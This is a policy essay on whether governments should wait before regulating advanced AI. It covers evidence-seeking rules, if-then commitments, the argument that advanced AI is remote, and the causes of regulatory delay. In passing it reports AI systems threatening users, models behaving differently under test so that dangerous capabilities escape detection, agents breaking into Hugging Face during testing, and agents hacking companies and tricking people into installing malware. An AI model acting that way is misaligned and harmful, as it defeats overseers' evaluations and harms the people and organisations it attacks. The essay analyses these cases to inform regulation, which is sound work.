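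Casper and colleagues argue against waiting for more evidence before regulating AI, partly because companies control much of that evidence. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes threatened its users, and Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong. They also argue that a good safety record is weak evidence about the risk of unprecedented disasters. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded on its tenth. Casper and colleagues compare calls for more evidence on AI with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' use of scientific uncertainty to delay regulation. One essay that called for more evidence had 17 authors, and they found that five had company affiliations the essay had not disclosed.

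The authors should have disclosed those affiliations, but people with an interest in delay can still be right that a particular rule is premature. The argument about who controls the evidence is stronger because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement for nutrition labels is a process rule. They accept that limited knowledge can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules now. They list 15 evidence-seeking measures, including registration of frontier models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

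The two-year example supports this argument. Suppose the government would learn nothing by simply waiting, but a reporting rule costing 1 would reveal whether the systems were harmful. The rule would reduce the expected total cost from 16 to 11. The government should be willing to pay up to 6, the option value, for that information.

The distinction is less clear in practice, because a thorough independent assessment before release could delay a product for months, much as a temporary ban would. Casper and colleagues argue persuasively that mistakenly requiring a company to register a model does little harm, but their argument is weaker for some of the 15 measures.

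The two sides also disagree less than they first appear to, since the 2024 essay applied its high standard only to highly committal policy. Newsom commissioned the California report in the month he vetoed SB 1047, and Bommasani was one of its two lead writers. The report says that evidence should include simulations, historical comparisons and theoretical predictions as well as observed harm. It argues that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do enormous damage. It recommends public transparency, third-party evaluations and a system for reporting harmful events, which all resemble measures on Casper's list. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarises where AI researchers agree, also calls for policymakers to set up reporting by frontier developers.

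The evidence needed to justify costly restrictions is still in dispute. Bommasani and colleagues want policymakers to concentrate on marginal risk, the danger AI adds to what people could already do with tools such as search engines. Casper and colleagues, responding to similar proposals, argue that any forecast of future marginal risk will be partly speculative. Both points seem right. A government should ask what a model adds to existing dangers, but it cannot insist on a firm answer about models that don't exist yet.

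Uncertainty is a poor reason to postpone inexpensive reporting rules, because those rules would reduce the uncertainty. But Casper and colleagues compared seven jurisdictions in February 2025 and found that the United States and the United Kingdom each had only one of the 15 measures they examined fully in place, a government AI institute. Some American states have since required developers to report incidents and publish safety frameworks.

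### Deciding now what will happen later

A government can also decide in advance what it will do if a particular event occurs. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop this approach for AI companies, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Under an if-then commitment, if a model has a certain capability, the developer must either have certain protections in place or delay the model.

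Karnofsky's main example is a model that could guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. Under his commitment, a developer could release such a model only if determined users would reliably fail to get that help from it. The developer would also have to store the model securely enough that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that could not do this should neither release nor keep the model.

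Such commitments are attractive because people can agree on them even if they disagree about how soon dangerous models will arrive. Those who expect such models soon can expect protections soon, while those who expect them much later, or never, accept little more than the cost of testing. A legislature that wrote the commitment into law would also be more likely to follow through, because the duty would start without another vote.

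Sunset and review clauses deal with the opposite problem, that a rule may turn out to be unnecessary. A sunset clause ends a rule on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. A review clause requires officials to reconsider the rule but leaves it in force, as California's yearly review of its definition of frontier models does. A deadlock in the legislature would therefore end a rule with a sunset clause but not one with a review clause. This makes a sunset clause risky for a rule against catastrophic harm, unless legislators are confident that they could renew the rule in time.

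Advance commitments can fail because testers miss the capability. Karnofsky accepts that tests will probably never completely rule out a dangerous capability. The most direct test would be to have novices try to make a real weapon, so testers use safer and easier substitutes, such as questions about biology. A model that fails these tests might succeed with different instructions or better tools. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. In the two-year example, a test that misses half of all harmful systems raises the loss from waiting to 13, the same as when the government acts only half the time. Karnofsky suggests leaving a margin, so that protections start when a model comes close to the capability.

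It is also hard to decide who should judge whether a model has crossed the threshold. President Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models contains a trigger of this kind. The National Security Agency sets a classified threshold for hacking ability and also decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the agencies involved can catch their mistakes, and proposes that federally funded research centres act as independent assessors. There may be good reasons to keep details of hacking tests secret, but independent assessors with security clearance could check the agency's work without publishing those details. The trigger is also weak, because it leads only to a request for early access.

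Companies may also abandon commitments that become expensive. Karnofsky expects that voluntary promises will not stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and he wants regulation to back these promises eventually. He suggests that early commitments include an escape clause that lets a company stop complying if a less careful rival is close to building a more capable model. This is understandable for a single company, but if every company has such a clause, one careless developer could release all the others from their promises.

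Even a clear warning may not prompt anyone to act. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines a commitment written in 2020 to pause AI development if models showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behaviour. It argues that models have since done this, or nearly so, and that companies should pause. The example shows how hard such triggers are to write, though not that real ones fail, since nobody was bound by this one. "What looks like deceptive behaviour" could cover anything from a contrived laboratory result to a serious attempt to escape human control, so a law with that wording might have stopped development over something harmless.

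Karnofsky also warns that if-then commitments suit sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents. A hiring tool that wrongly rejects a few applicants at each of a thousand companies might never set off a trigger, even if the total damage were large. To address such harm, a government would need rules that apply from the start, which it could revise as complaints and incident reports came in.

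## How has the view that advanced AI is remote been used to justify waiting?

Governments can most easily defend waiting when a danger is far off, because they can expect little harm in the meantime and plenty of time to learn. Since at least 2015, scientists, scholars and officials have applied this reasoning to advanced AI, arguing that it is too distant or speculative to justify binding rules now. This remoteness argument has several versions, and some of the people who make it would reject one another's reasons.

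Written out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. The gravest harms that people cite in favour of strict AI rules would come only from advanced AI.
2. Advanced AI is a long way off, will never exist, or will take a long time to affect much.
3. Governments will see it coming early enough to write rules and bring them into force.
4. Rules written now would have real costs and would probably fit the eventual systems badly.
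5. Governments should therefore not adopt binding rules for advanced AI yet.

People mostly argue about how far off advanced AI is, but the case for waiting depends just as much on how much warning governments will get. A government that needs seven years to write a law and bring it into force cannot wait for a warning that comes two years ahead. The argument also applies only to harms that depend on advanced AI, so it gives no reason to postpone rules on a hiring tool that already rejects qualified applicants.

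### Decades or centuries away

In 2015 Andrew Ng, who had built AI systems at Google before moving to the Chinese search company Baidu, compared working to prevent AI from turning evil to "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". He told Splinter, in *The case against killer robots*, that he did not work on the problem because evil AI might be hundreds or even thousands of years away and he did not know how to work on it productively.

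Ng pointed to the machine translation systems of the time, which had processed far more English and Chinese text than anyone could read in a lifetime but still translated much worse than people. He concluded that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. This evidence is now outdated. Ten years later, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who are sceptical of superintelligence, wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that large language models had made it relatively trivial to develop a translation application.

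Ng was also explaining his own choice of research, not advising a legislature. The White House addressed the policy question in October 2016 in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the US government. The council agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that AI as capable as a person across the full range of mental tasks was at least decades away. The covering letter called such AI "very unlikely" within 20 years. The council concluded that long-term worries about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy".

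The council had good reason to distrust bold forecasts. It recalled that the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would outplay people at chess within ten years, but it took 40. The council also acknowledged that experts' estimates for the arrival of general AI ranged from 2030 to centuries away. Given that range, a policymaker could reasonably have prepared for an early arrival as well as a late one.

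The council's second argument did not depend on when advanced AI might arrive. The council held that the government should adopt "almost exactly the same" policies in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. It thought the best way to prepare for speculative risks was to deal with existing problems of security, privacy and safety, and to fund research on longer-term problems. It also wanted the government to monitor progress in AI.

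That argument works for research funding and computer security, which are useful in either case. It works less well for control, because a duty to test a model before a company uses it internally would waste money on a photo-labelling system but could be essential for a model capable of escaping its test environment. *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* raises another difference, arguing that once people can buy intelligence, the rich will buy more of it and use it to get richer, until ordinary people can no longer follow the most important policy discussions. A government that took this seriously would care a great deal about who owned the most capable systems.

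### "Effectively proven wrong"

Officials in the second Trump administration went further in August 2025. *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) describes a change of tone within the industry itself. Early in the year, OpenAI's Sam Altman had been eager to say that AGI appeared imminent, but by August he was calling the term unhelpful. OpenAI had just released GPT-5, which disappointed many people who had expected a larger advance.

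David Sacks, the White House special adviser for AI and crypto, declared on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong", as Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reports. In the full post, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), he wrote that "doomers" had predicted the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become superintelligent. Instead, he said, the leading models performed about equally well, companies kept overtaking one another, and models were developing different strengths. He added that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change".

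Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, was less careful. According to *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress* (Mowshowitz, 2025), he called the notion of imminent AGI "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong".

Sacks had evidence against one company pulling far ahead of the rest, but that is little help in predicting when advanced AI will arrive, because five companies could reach it within months of one another. Krishnan's claim needs even more support. The absence of AGI in August 2025 refuted only predictions that it would arrive by then, and Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, points out that almost nobody had made them. He compares Krishnan's reasoning to dismissing a 1906 warning about a growing risk of war between the great powers because no such war had broken out by 1911. He accepts that Krishnan had a reasonable case if "imminent" meant within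 about a year.

A forecast can be sceptical by Silicon Valley's standards and still leave lawmakers little time, because a year is a very short period for a legislature. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of inflated claims about AI, wrote in the New York Times in early September 2025 that the fever dream of imminent superintelligence was breaking. Yet according to Mowshowitz, Marcus expected AGI in roughly 8 to 15 years. The European Commission's withdrawn liability directive would have let the Commission wait seven years before reporting on strict liability.

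### Ill-defined or impossible

Some writers think it makes no sense to ask when advanced AI will arrive. Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, argued in 2025 that AGI is an illusion that distorts how governments approach digital technology. Narayanan and Kapoor call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They argue that intelligence is not a single scale on which a machine could overtake people, and that the important measure is power, the ability to change one's surroundings, which people have always gained through tools. They therefore compare AI with people who use AI, rather than with people working unaided, and they expect AI to have a decisive advantage at relatively few real-world tasks.

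This is a good objection to a law that takes effect "when AGI arrives", because nobody could agree on the day, but a poor one to laws that avoid the term. California sets its threshold for frontier models in computing operations, and Karnofsky's if-then commitments are tied to particular abilities, such as guiding a novice through making a weapon. A model with that ability would be dangerous whether or not "superintelligence" is a coherent idea. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept that AI's capabilities are likely to keep increasing indefinitely.

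The lack of a definition can also be a reason to start early. *The Wicked Nature of AGI* (Doker, 2025) treats AGI as a "wicked problem", a term from social planning for a problem that people cannot define clearly or solve once and for all. Doker argues that the period before AGI is the best time to work out how to regulate it, and wants flexible rules that officials keep revising. She cites the legal scholar Tobias Mahler, who warns that if companies deploy AGI before specific rules exist, the chance to shape its arrival will be lost. However, flexible rules make it harder for companies to plan, because their duties keep changing.

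### Slow to spread

The best-developed version of the remoteness argument accepts that AI may improve quickly but denies that society will change at the same speed. Narayanan and Kapoor treat inventing AI methods, developing products and getting people to adopt them as separate steps, each of which takes time. Factories did not benefit much from electricity until nearly 40 years after the first central power station, because owners had to redesign whole buildings and production lines around it. A survey found that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

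In "AI as Normal Technology," Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect safety concerns to slow the adoption of AI where mistakes can do serious harm. In one example, a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for the condition. Hospitals that learn of such failures will be slow to trust the next tool. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI will transform the economy over decades, which would give institutions time to adapt.

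This version does not depend on how good the latest model is. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor found it strange that GPT-5 had won them supporters. They expected slow effects even if capabilities advanced rapidly, so neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough would be evidence for or against their view. Their argument therefore does not support Krishnan's reasoning from GPT-5.

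They do recommend action, favouring incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and transparency from developers, and they want regulators to fill gaps that market pressure leaves. They oppose "nonproliferation", meaning restrictions on who can obtain powerful models, such as licences or bans on publishing a model's weights. They think such restrictions would be hard to enforce and would concentrate power in a few companies. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, notes that their argument does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

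Unlike the 2016 White House council, Narayanan and Kapoor think the right policy depends partly on how AI will develop. Publishing models openly would spread the means of defence if AI is an ordinary technology, but could release something uncontrollable if it is not. They recommend cautiously encouraging open models for now and being ready to change course. But nobody can recall published weights, so a government that changed its mind could restrict only later models.

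The argument from slow adoption does not extend to criminals, who can use a new model on the day it comes out. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, asked whether AI was a normal technology at all. He accepted that account of the labour market but thought the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons justified extraordinary government action. The Knight First Amendment Institute's reply in May 2026, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, agreed that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption".

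Narayanan and Kapoor's case against strict rules on misuse rests instead on resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from attacks. They want governments to pay for AI-assisted security testing in hospitals and power grids, and to improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. They estimate that restricting models would gain a few months at most before others caught up. This is a serious argument about which measures work, but it gives governments no reason to postpone the decision. Narayanan and Kapoor also complain that Washington has done too little on resilience as well.

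In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any customer had adopted the model. The incident exposed another limit of the thesis, because slow adoption does not protect against accidents during testing. Their newsletter had summarised the thesis as the claim that AI's benefits and risks come when people deploy it, not when they develop it.

### A distraction from present harm

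In a 2017 talk, Ng said that hype about evil AI was being used to whitewash a much more serious problem, the loss of jobs to automation (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2017). Krishnan also called talk of imminent AGI a distraction, but he did so as an official in an administration that was trying to stop states from regulating AI. People can therefore use the same complaint to argue for more rules on existing systems or for fewer rules altogether.

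The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, says in *The AGI Mythology* that the race to build AGI gives governments "an excuse to sit on their hands" while existing systems affect their citizens. On this account, the promise of AGI, rather than its distance, helps officials postpone rules. A government that believes it is racing for a decisive technology may be very reluctant to slow its own companies down.

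By December 2026 the US Congress had passed no general law on either frontier models or automated hiring, so it does not appear to have traded one for the other. A parliament that spends a month on extinction risk does have a month less for hiring tools, but it does not have to choose between them. An incident-reporting system, for example, could cover both.

### From the argument to the wording of a law

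The view that advanced AI is remote can shape a law without appearing in its text, as it did in the European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021. The draft classified a system as high-risk mainly by its "intended purpose", the use that the provider described in its instructions, promotional material and technical documentation. This suits a tool that does one job, but a model that can draft a letter, screen an applicant and write software has no single intended purpose, so its maker could have escaped the high-risk duties by not naming a sensitive use.

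Under the draft, a company that adapted such a model into a hiring tool would have become the provider and taken on the duties, including responsibility for the quality of training data it had never seen. The model's maker, which had the data, would have had no duties under the high-risk rules.

The draft also made it easier to add familiar dangers than new ones. The Commission could extend the high-risk list by itself, but only within eight areas the draft named, and only for uses at least as risky as those already listed. It had to consider, among other factors, whether reports or documented allegations showed that a use had already caused harm or raised significant concerns. It also had to consider how severe the harm could be, so the draft did not require proof of past harm. But to cover an unprecedented danger outside the eight areas, the EU would have had to amend the law.

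Narayanan and Kapoor defend such a burden of proof, arguing that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This principle is a stronger objection to a ban than to a duty to keep records or report accidents, which restricts developers much less. It can also become circular if only the developer has the evidence that would justify the rule.

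Timing also matters when officials estimate whether a rule is worth its cost, because they usually discount future harm, counting it for less the later it comes. A harm H that occurs in t years has a present value of H / (1 + r)^t, where r is the yearly discount rate. US guidance from 2003 told agencies to use rates of 3 and 7 per cent. The table applies these rates to a $1 billion harm that is certain to occur.

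| Years until the harm | Present value at 3 per cent | Present value at 7 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $744 million | $508 million |
| 50 | $228 million | $34 million |

A rule that costs $100 million today and prevents the whole harm passes this test in three of the four cases. It fails only if the harm is 50 years away and officials use the higher rate. At that rate, moving the expected date from 50 years away to 10 makes the harm count about 15 times as much, so an official who is wrong about the date can reject a rule whose benefits far exceed its cost. The EU's draft set no discount rate. The calculation shows how a belief about timing could affect a decision that looks purely technical.

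The structure of the draft EU AI Act suits AI systems that each do one job, but this does not prove that its drafters had considered advanced AI and judged it remote. After ChatGPT made general-purpose models familiar, Parliament and the Council added duties for them before the Act became law in 2024.

### Preparing early and waiting for an alarm

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, answered Ng in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. If astronomers found a large asteroid that would hit the Earth in 50 years, he argued, nobody would propose waiting until the last few years to start work. When to begin depends on how long the preparation takes as well as how far off the danger is. In his corrected version of the Mars comparison, humanity is already working on a plan to move to Mars but has given no thought to what people will breathe there.

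The slow pace of lawmaking supports Russell's point about preparation. The EU's duties for high-risk AI systems will begin in December 2027, more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them. A legislature this slow would have to start well before it was sure that advanced AI was coming.

The best answer to Russell is that astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path, while nobody knows what advanced AI will look like, so early work may prepare for the wrong thing. This happened to the Commission, which wrote its 2021 draft 19 months before ChatGPT appeared. Others later added the rules for general-purpose models. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that trying to predict electricity at the start of the Industrial Revolution would have been futile. But this uncertainty is a stronger argument against detailed technical rules than against preparation in general. Trained inspectors,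 a reporting system and a legal power to demand information would be useful for many kinds of AI.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, disputed the premise that there will be clear warning before advanced AI arrives in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He began with an experiment in which psychologists let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75 per cent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored it did so only 10 per cent of the time. Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm helps because everyone who hears it knows that the others know about the danger too, so nobody feels foolish for leaving, and he expected no such signal for AGI.

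In his view, experts would not supply one either. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for another 50 years, but the brothers flew in 1903. Three years before he produced a nuclear chain reaction in uranium, the physicist Enrico Fermi thought one was very probably impossible. Even people at the frontier of a field can think a breakthrough is distant until shortly before it happens.

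Yudkowsky picked cases in which experts were too pessimistic, but experts have also been too optimistic, as in Simon's chess forecast. The organisers of a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College hoped that ten researchers could make significant progress towards machine intelligence in two months. More importantly, Yudkowsky's argument would have applied equally well in 1960. It shows that calm among experts is weak evidence that advanced AI is remote, but not that advanced AI is near. He may also have been too gloomy about warnings, since Anthropic's Mythos alarmed the White House in 2026, although the alarm did not produce a law.

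A third reply is that there is nothing left to wait for. In a February 2026 comment in *Nature*, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued that current AI has human-level general intelligence. They reasoned that general intelligence does not require perfection or mastery of every subject, since no human has either.

A sceptic could reply that if AGI arrived without anyone agreeing that it had, and most people went to work as usual the next day, then it was never the turning point that the warnings described. Narayanan and Kapoor had already suggested that people might not know whether AGI existed even after someone had built it. This is a strong argument against treating AGI as the moment of disaster. But it also removes an excuse for waiting, because a government that had planned to act once human-level AI arrived could not be confident that it hadn't arrived already.

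### How the forecasts turned out

By late 2026, AI systems could prove theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades, and they often finished software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. The table compares earlier forecasts with what AI could do by then.

| Forecast | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ng, 2015: evil AI may be hundreds of years away | Impossible to score yet, but translation no longer supports it |
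| National Science and Technology Council, 2016: general AI is very unlikely within 20 years | Ten years remain, and researchers disagree about whether it already exists |
| Dario Amodei of Anthropic, March 2025: AI will write 90 per cent of code within three to six months | Too early: Mowshowitz put the share at about 40 per cent that September |
| Krishnan, August 2025: imminent AGI is "effectively proven wrong" | Correct for 2025, but a poor guide to the following year |
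| Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025: economic effects will take decades | Consistent with national figures up to May 2026 |

The national figures in the last row come from Thompson, who noted in May that American growth was about average and unemployment was below 5 per cent. Employment and wages were rising even in jobs that seemed vulnerable to AI. Averages can hide losses among particular groups, such as people looking for a first job, and one year of data cannot confirm a forecast about decades. Still, predictions that AI would transform the economy almost at once have been no more accurate than predictions that capable AI was far away.

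Narayanan and Kapoor's claims about AI research were weaker. In September 2025 they thought the field was "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. AI systems now do a growing share of the research at the leading developers. Their original essay had predicted a gradual increase of this kind, and the research is not fully automated. But the increase has been fast enough that members of Congress have proposed letting regulators limit it.

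They also expect that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Results in mathematics and hacking cannot test these predictions. If AI clearly beat such teams at either task, it would cast serious doubt on their claim that people with good tools can keep up.

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid AI progress, thinks the whole approach is mistaken. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly and objects to setting some dangers aside as "speculative" or not immediate enough. The second objection is sound even for someone who expects slow progress because, as the discounting example shows, a distant harm can still justify a rule if the harm is large and the rule is cheap.

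### How officials speak now

American officials have changed how they talk about AI faster than they have changed the law. On the first day of his second term, President Trump revoked President Biden's order on safety testing. Sacks wrote that "Oppenheimer has left the building". Eight months later, the White House opposed on security grounds Anthropic's plan to widen access to its Mythos model from roughly 50 companies to 120. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* attributes the change of tone to Mythos.

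The June 2026 order on frontier models combined the administration's older language about innovation with newer language about security. Its title was "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" (Pompilio, 2026, *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*). In the accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House still praised the president for eliminating "overreaching and harmful AI policies" and unleashing innovation. By December the administration had a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, although administration officials had dismissed the idea of imminent AGI 16 months before.

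An administration that uses the term "super intelligence" for its own task force can no longer easily tell Congress that the subject is science fiction. The name does not show, however, that officials now expect machines to surpass people at everything. Mythos worried them because of what it could already do to computer systems, which could also have worried someone who thought AGI was 50 years away. "Super intelligence" may also appeal to politicians as a prize to win.

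In Europe the change began earlier. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, used her 2023 State of the Union address to repeat a warning by AI researchers and executives that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In May 2025 she told a conference on the EU budget that when the EU negotiated its current budget, it had expected AI to approach human reasoning only around 2050. She now expected this in 2026. Scientists later asked her to retract the forecast, which they thought repeated AI companies' marketing. Her officials proposed postponing the high-risk rules six months after the speech, when she was no longer describing human-level AI as remote.

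## Did the belief that advanced AI is remote cause the delays?

The belief that advanced AI is remote probably helps explain why governments made so few rules for it before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. It explains much less about the delays since 2024, most of which affected systems that companies were already using.

If governments delayed because they believed advanced AI was remote, we would expect them to have been slower to regulate the most advanced systems than ordinary ones, such as hiring tools. We would also expect officials to have said that advanced AI was distant when they explained a delay, and the delays to have become shorter as officials came to expect advanced AI sooner.

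A weaker version of the claim is that officials never argued that advanced AI was remote; they just didn't think about it. Their silence would then prove little, because people don't explain why they ignore something that hasn't occurred to them. The best test of this version is what governments did once they started to take advanced AI seriously.

### The reasons officials gave

| Decision | Systems affected | Reason given | Did officials cite remoteness? |
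|---|---|---|---|
| US science council says worries about superintelligence should barely affect policy, 2016 | Advanced AI | General AI is at least decades away | Yes |
| California's governor vetoes SB 1047, 2024 | Frontier models | The bill chose the wrong models and lacked evidence about how AI was developing | Not directly |
| Canada's AI bill lapses, 2025 | High-impact systems | The parliamentary session ended | No |
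| Colorado delays its AI law, 2025 | Hiring tools and similar systems | Cost to the state and the economy | No |
| European Commission withdraws the liability directive, 2025 | Mainly high-risk systems | "No foreseeable agreement" | No |
| White House tries to stop state AI laws, 2025 | AI in general | Overregulation could slow AI development | No |
| EU postpones its high-risk duties, 2026 | Hiring tools, medical devices and others | Standards, guidance and national authorities were late | No |
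| Senate talks stall, September 2026 | Frontier models | The parties had not agreed on the bill | No |

Only the 2016 council openly relied on the belief that advanced AI is remote. Governor Newsom implied that the danger was not yet established when he asked for evidence about AI's trajectory, but he also wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe. Sriram Krishnan, the White House adviser, dismissed the idea that AGI is imminent only after the moratorium on state rules had failed in Congress, so his remark looks more like support for an existing policy than its cause.

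Officials' stated reasons are imperfect evidence of their motives, since they choose reasons that sound respectable. But for years it was respectable to say that AGI was far away. If that belief had been the main motive in most of these cases, more officials would probably have said so.

### Hiring tools have waited longer than frontier models

The European Commission proposed duties for hiring tools in its 2021 draft, and they will begin more than six and a half years later. That draft left out general-purpose models, yet the EU's duties for them began a little over four years after the draft and less than three years after ChatGPT's release. In the United States, Colorado repealed its duty of care for hiring tools and similar systems before it took effect, while California's law on frontier AI has been in force since January 2026.

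This order is the opposite of what one would expect if the belief that advanced AI is remote had caused the delays. However, a frontier model is not the same thing as advanced AI, and legislators can regulate frontier models without believing that AGI is near. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the sponsors were worried about things that had already happened, citing recent reports of AI agents hacking companies and trying to trick people into installing malicious software.

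California and Colorado ended up with duties to report and notify, but without the more demanding duties in their earlier bills. The burden a rule imposes therefore seems to predict delay better than the remoteness of the systems it covers. The EU is a partial exception, because its AI Office has had strong powers over general-purpose models since August 2026.

### What happened as the expected date moved closer

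Europe's record up to 2024 fits the claim fairly well, since lawmakers added duties for general-purpose models only after ChatGPT appeared. But they may have been reacting to a product their voters were using rather than to a new estimate of when AGI would arrive.

The belief that advanced AI is remote poorly explains the delays after 2024. Six months after von der Leyen brought forward her forecast for human-like reasoning, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties. Congress passed no law on frontier models in the months after Mythos alarmed the White House.

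The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports that most respondents expected AGI-like systems within a few years. Over half put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at or above the level they considered acceptable. Security specialists may worry more than most legislators do, but their answers suggest that not everyone close to government still thinks AGI is distant.

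Expecting advanced AI soon can even be a reason to avoid regulating it. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that AGI's promoters describe it as both imminent and long-term. Describing it as imminent makes quick investment and light regulation seem necessary, while pushing back the predicted date lets promoters avoid being held to account in the short term. If this is right, believing that AGI is near can lead to delay just as believing it is remote can, so a delay by itself is poor evidence of what officials believed.

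### Do people want stricter rules when they expect AI sooner?

UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) summarises an experiment on this question that the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran with 2,440 American adults. They told three randomly chosen groups that experts expected "transformative AI" to replace workers in many occupations by 2026, 2030 and 2060 respectively. A control group received no date. In general, people who read an earlier date were no more worried about losing jobs and no more willing to support limits on automation, money for retraining or a universal basic income.

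According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only the 2060 date significantly increased worry about job loss, perhaps because participants found it more believable. The dates also did little to change when participants expected job losses to occur, so the experiment is a weak test of how that belief affects people. The policies in the experiment concerned unemployment rather than AI oversight or liability. Legislators, who hear from experts and lobbyists repeatedly, might also respond differently from people who read one short text.

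Many Americans did not think AGI was remote. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports a 2023 survey in which the median guess was that AGI would arrive in two years, among respondents who thought it would happen at all. The survey also found widespread support for slowing down and regulating advanced AI. If Congress held back because people thought AGI was remote, those people were probably lawmakers and their advisers, since many voters did not share that view.

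*When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), a study of Swedish public opinion, warns that people's doubts about transformative AI might lead governments to invest too little in long-term safety. This is a reasonable worry, but the study did not test whether it happens.

### Do warnings about extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics blame the opposite belief, that advanced AI is near. They think dramatic warnings about advanced AI draw attention away from systems already affecting people, which could explain why governments have delayed rules for hiring tools while passing laws on frontier AI.

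*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested whether warnings about existential risk distract people from AI's immediate harms. The 10,800 participants were 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Each participant in the treatment groups saw five headlines, with short introductory texts, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. The control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across the treatment groups.

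Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the harms were within ten years and how large their impact would be. The table gives the main effects of the existential-risk headlines. The adjusted p-value measures how easily chance could produce such a result, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as significant.

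| Rating | Experiment | Change in average rating | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | February | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | June | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | February | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | June | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | May | −0.42 | 0.051 |
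| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | June | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | May | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | June | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 in the May experiment, which narrowly missed statistical significance and did not reappear in the larger June experiment. Participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

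These results are evidence against the idea that ordinary readers have a fixed amount of worry. They are less informative about legislatures, whose time is limited. Hoes and Gilardi measured how members of an online panel reacted to a handful of headlines, not to years of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the findings do not settle how institutions set agendas and allocate funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

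*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation of why investment in AI and fear of it rose together. In its account, ChatGPT attracted investors, and the rush to invest made people more worried about where AI was heading. Officials in Colorado and the EU did not blame work on advanced AI for the delays to hiring rules either.

### Lobbying and campaign money

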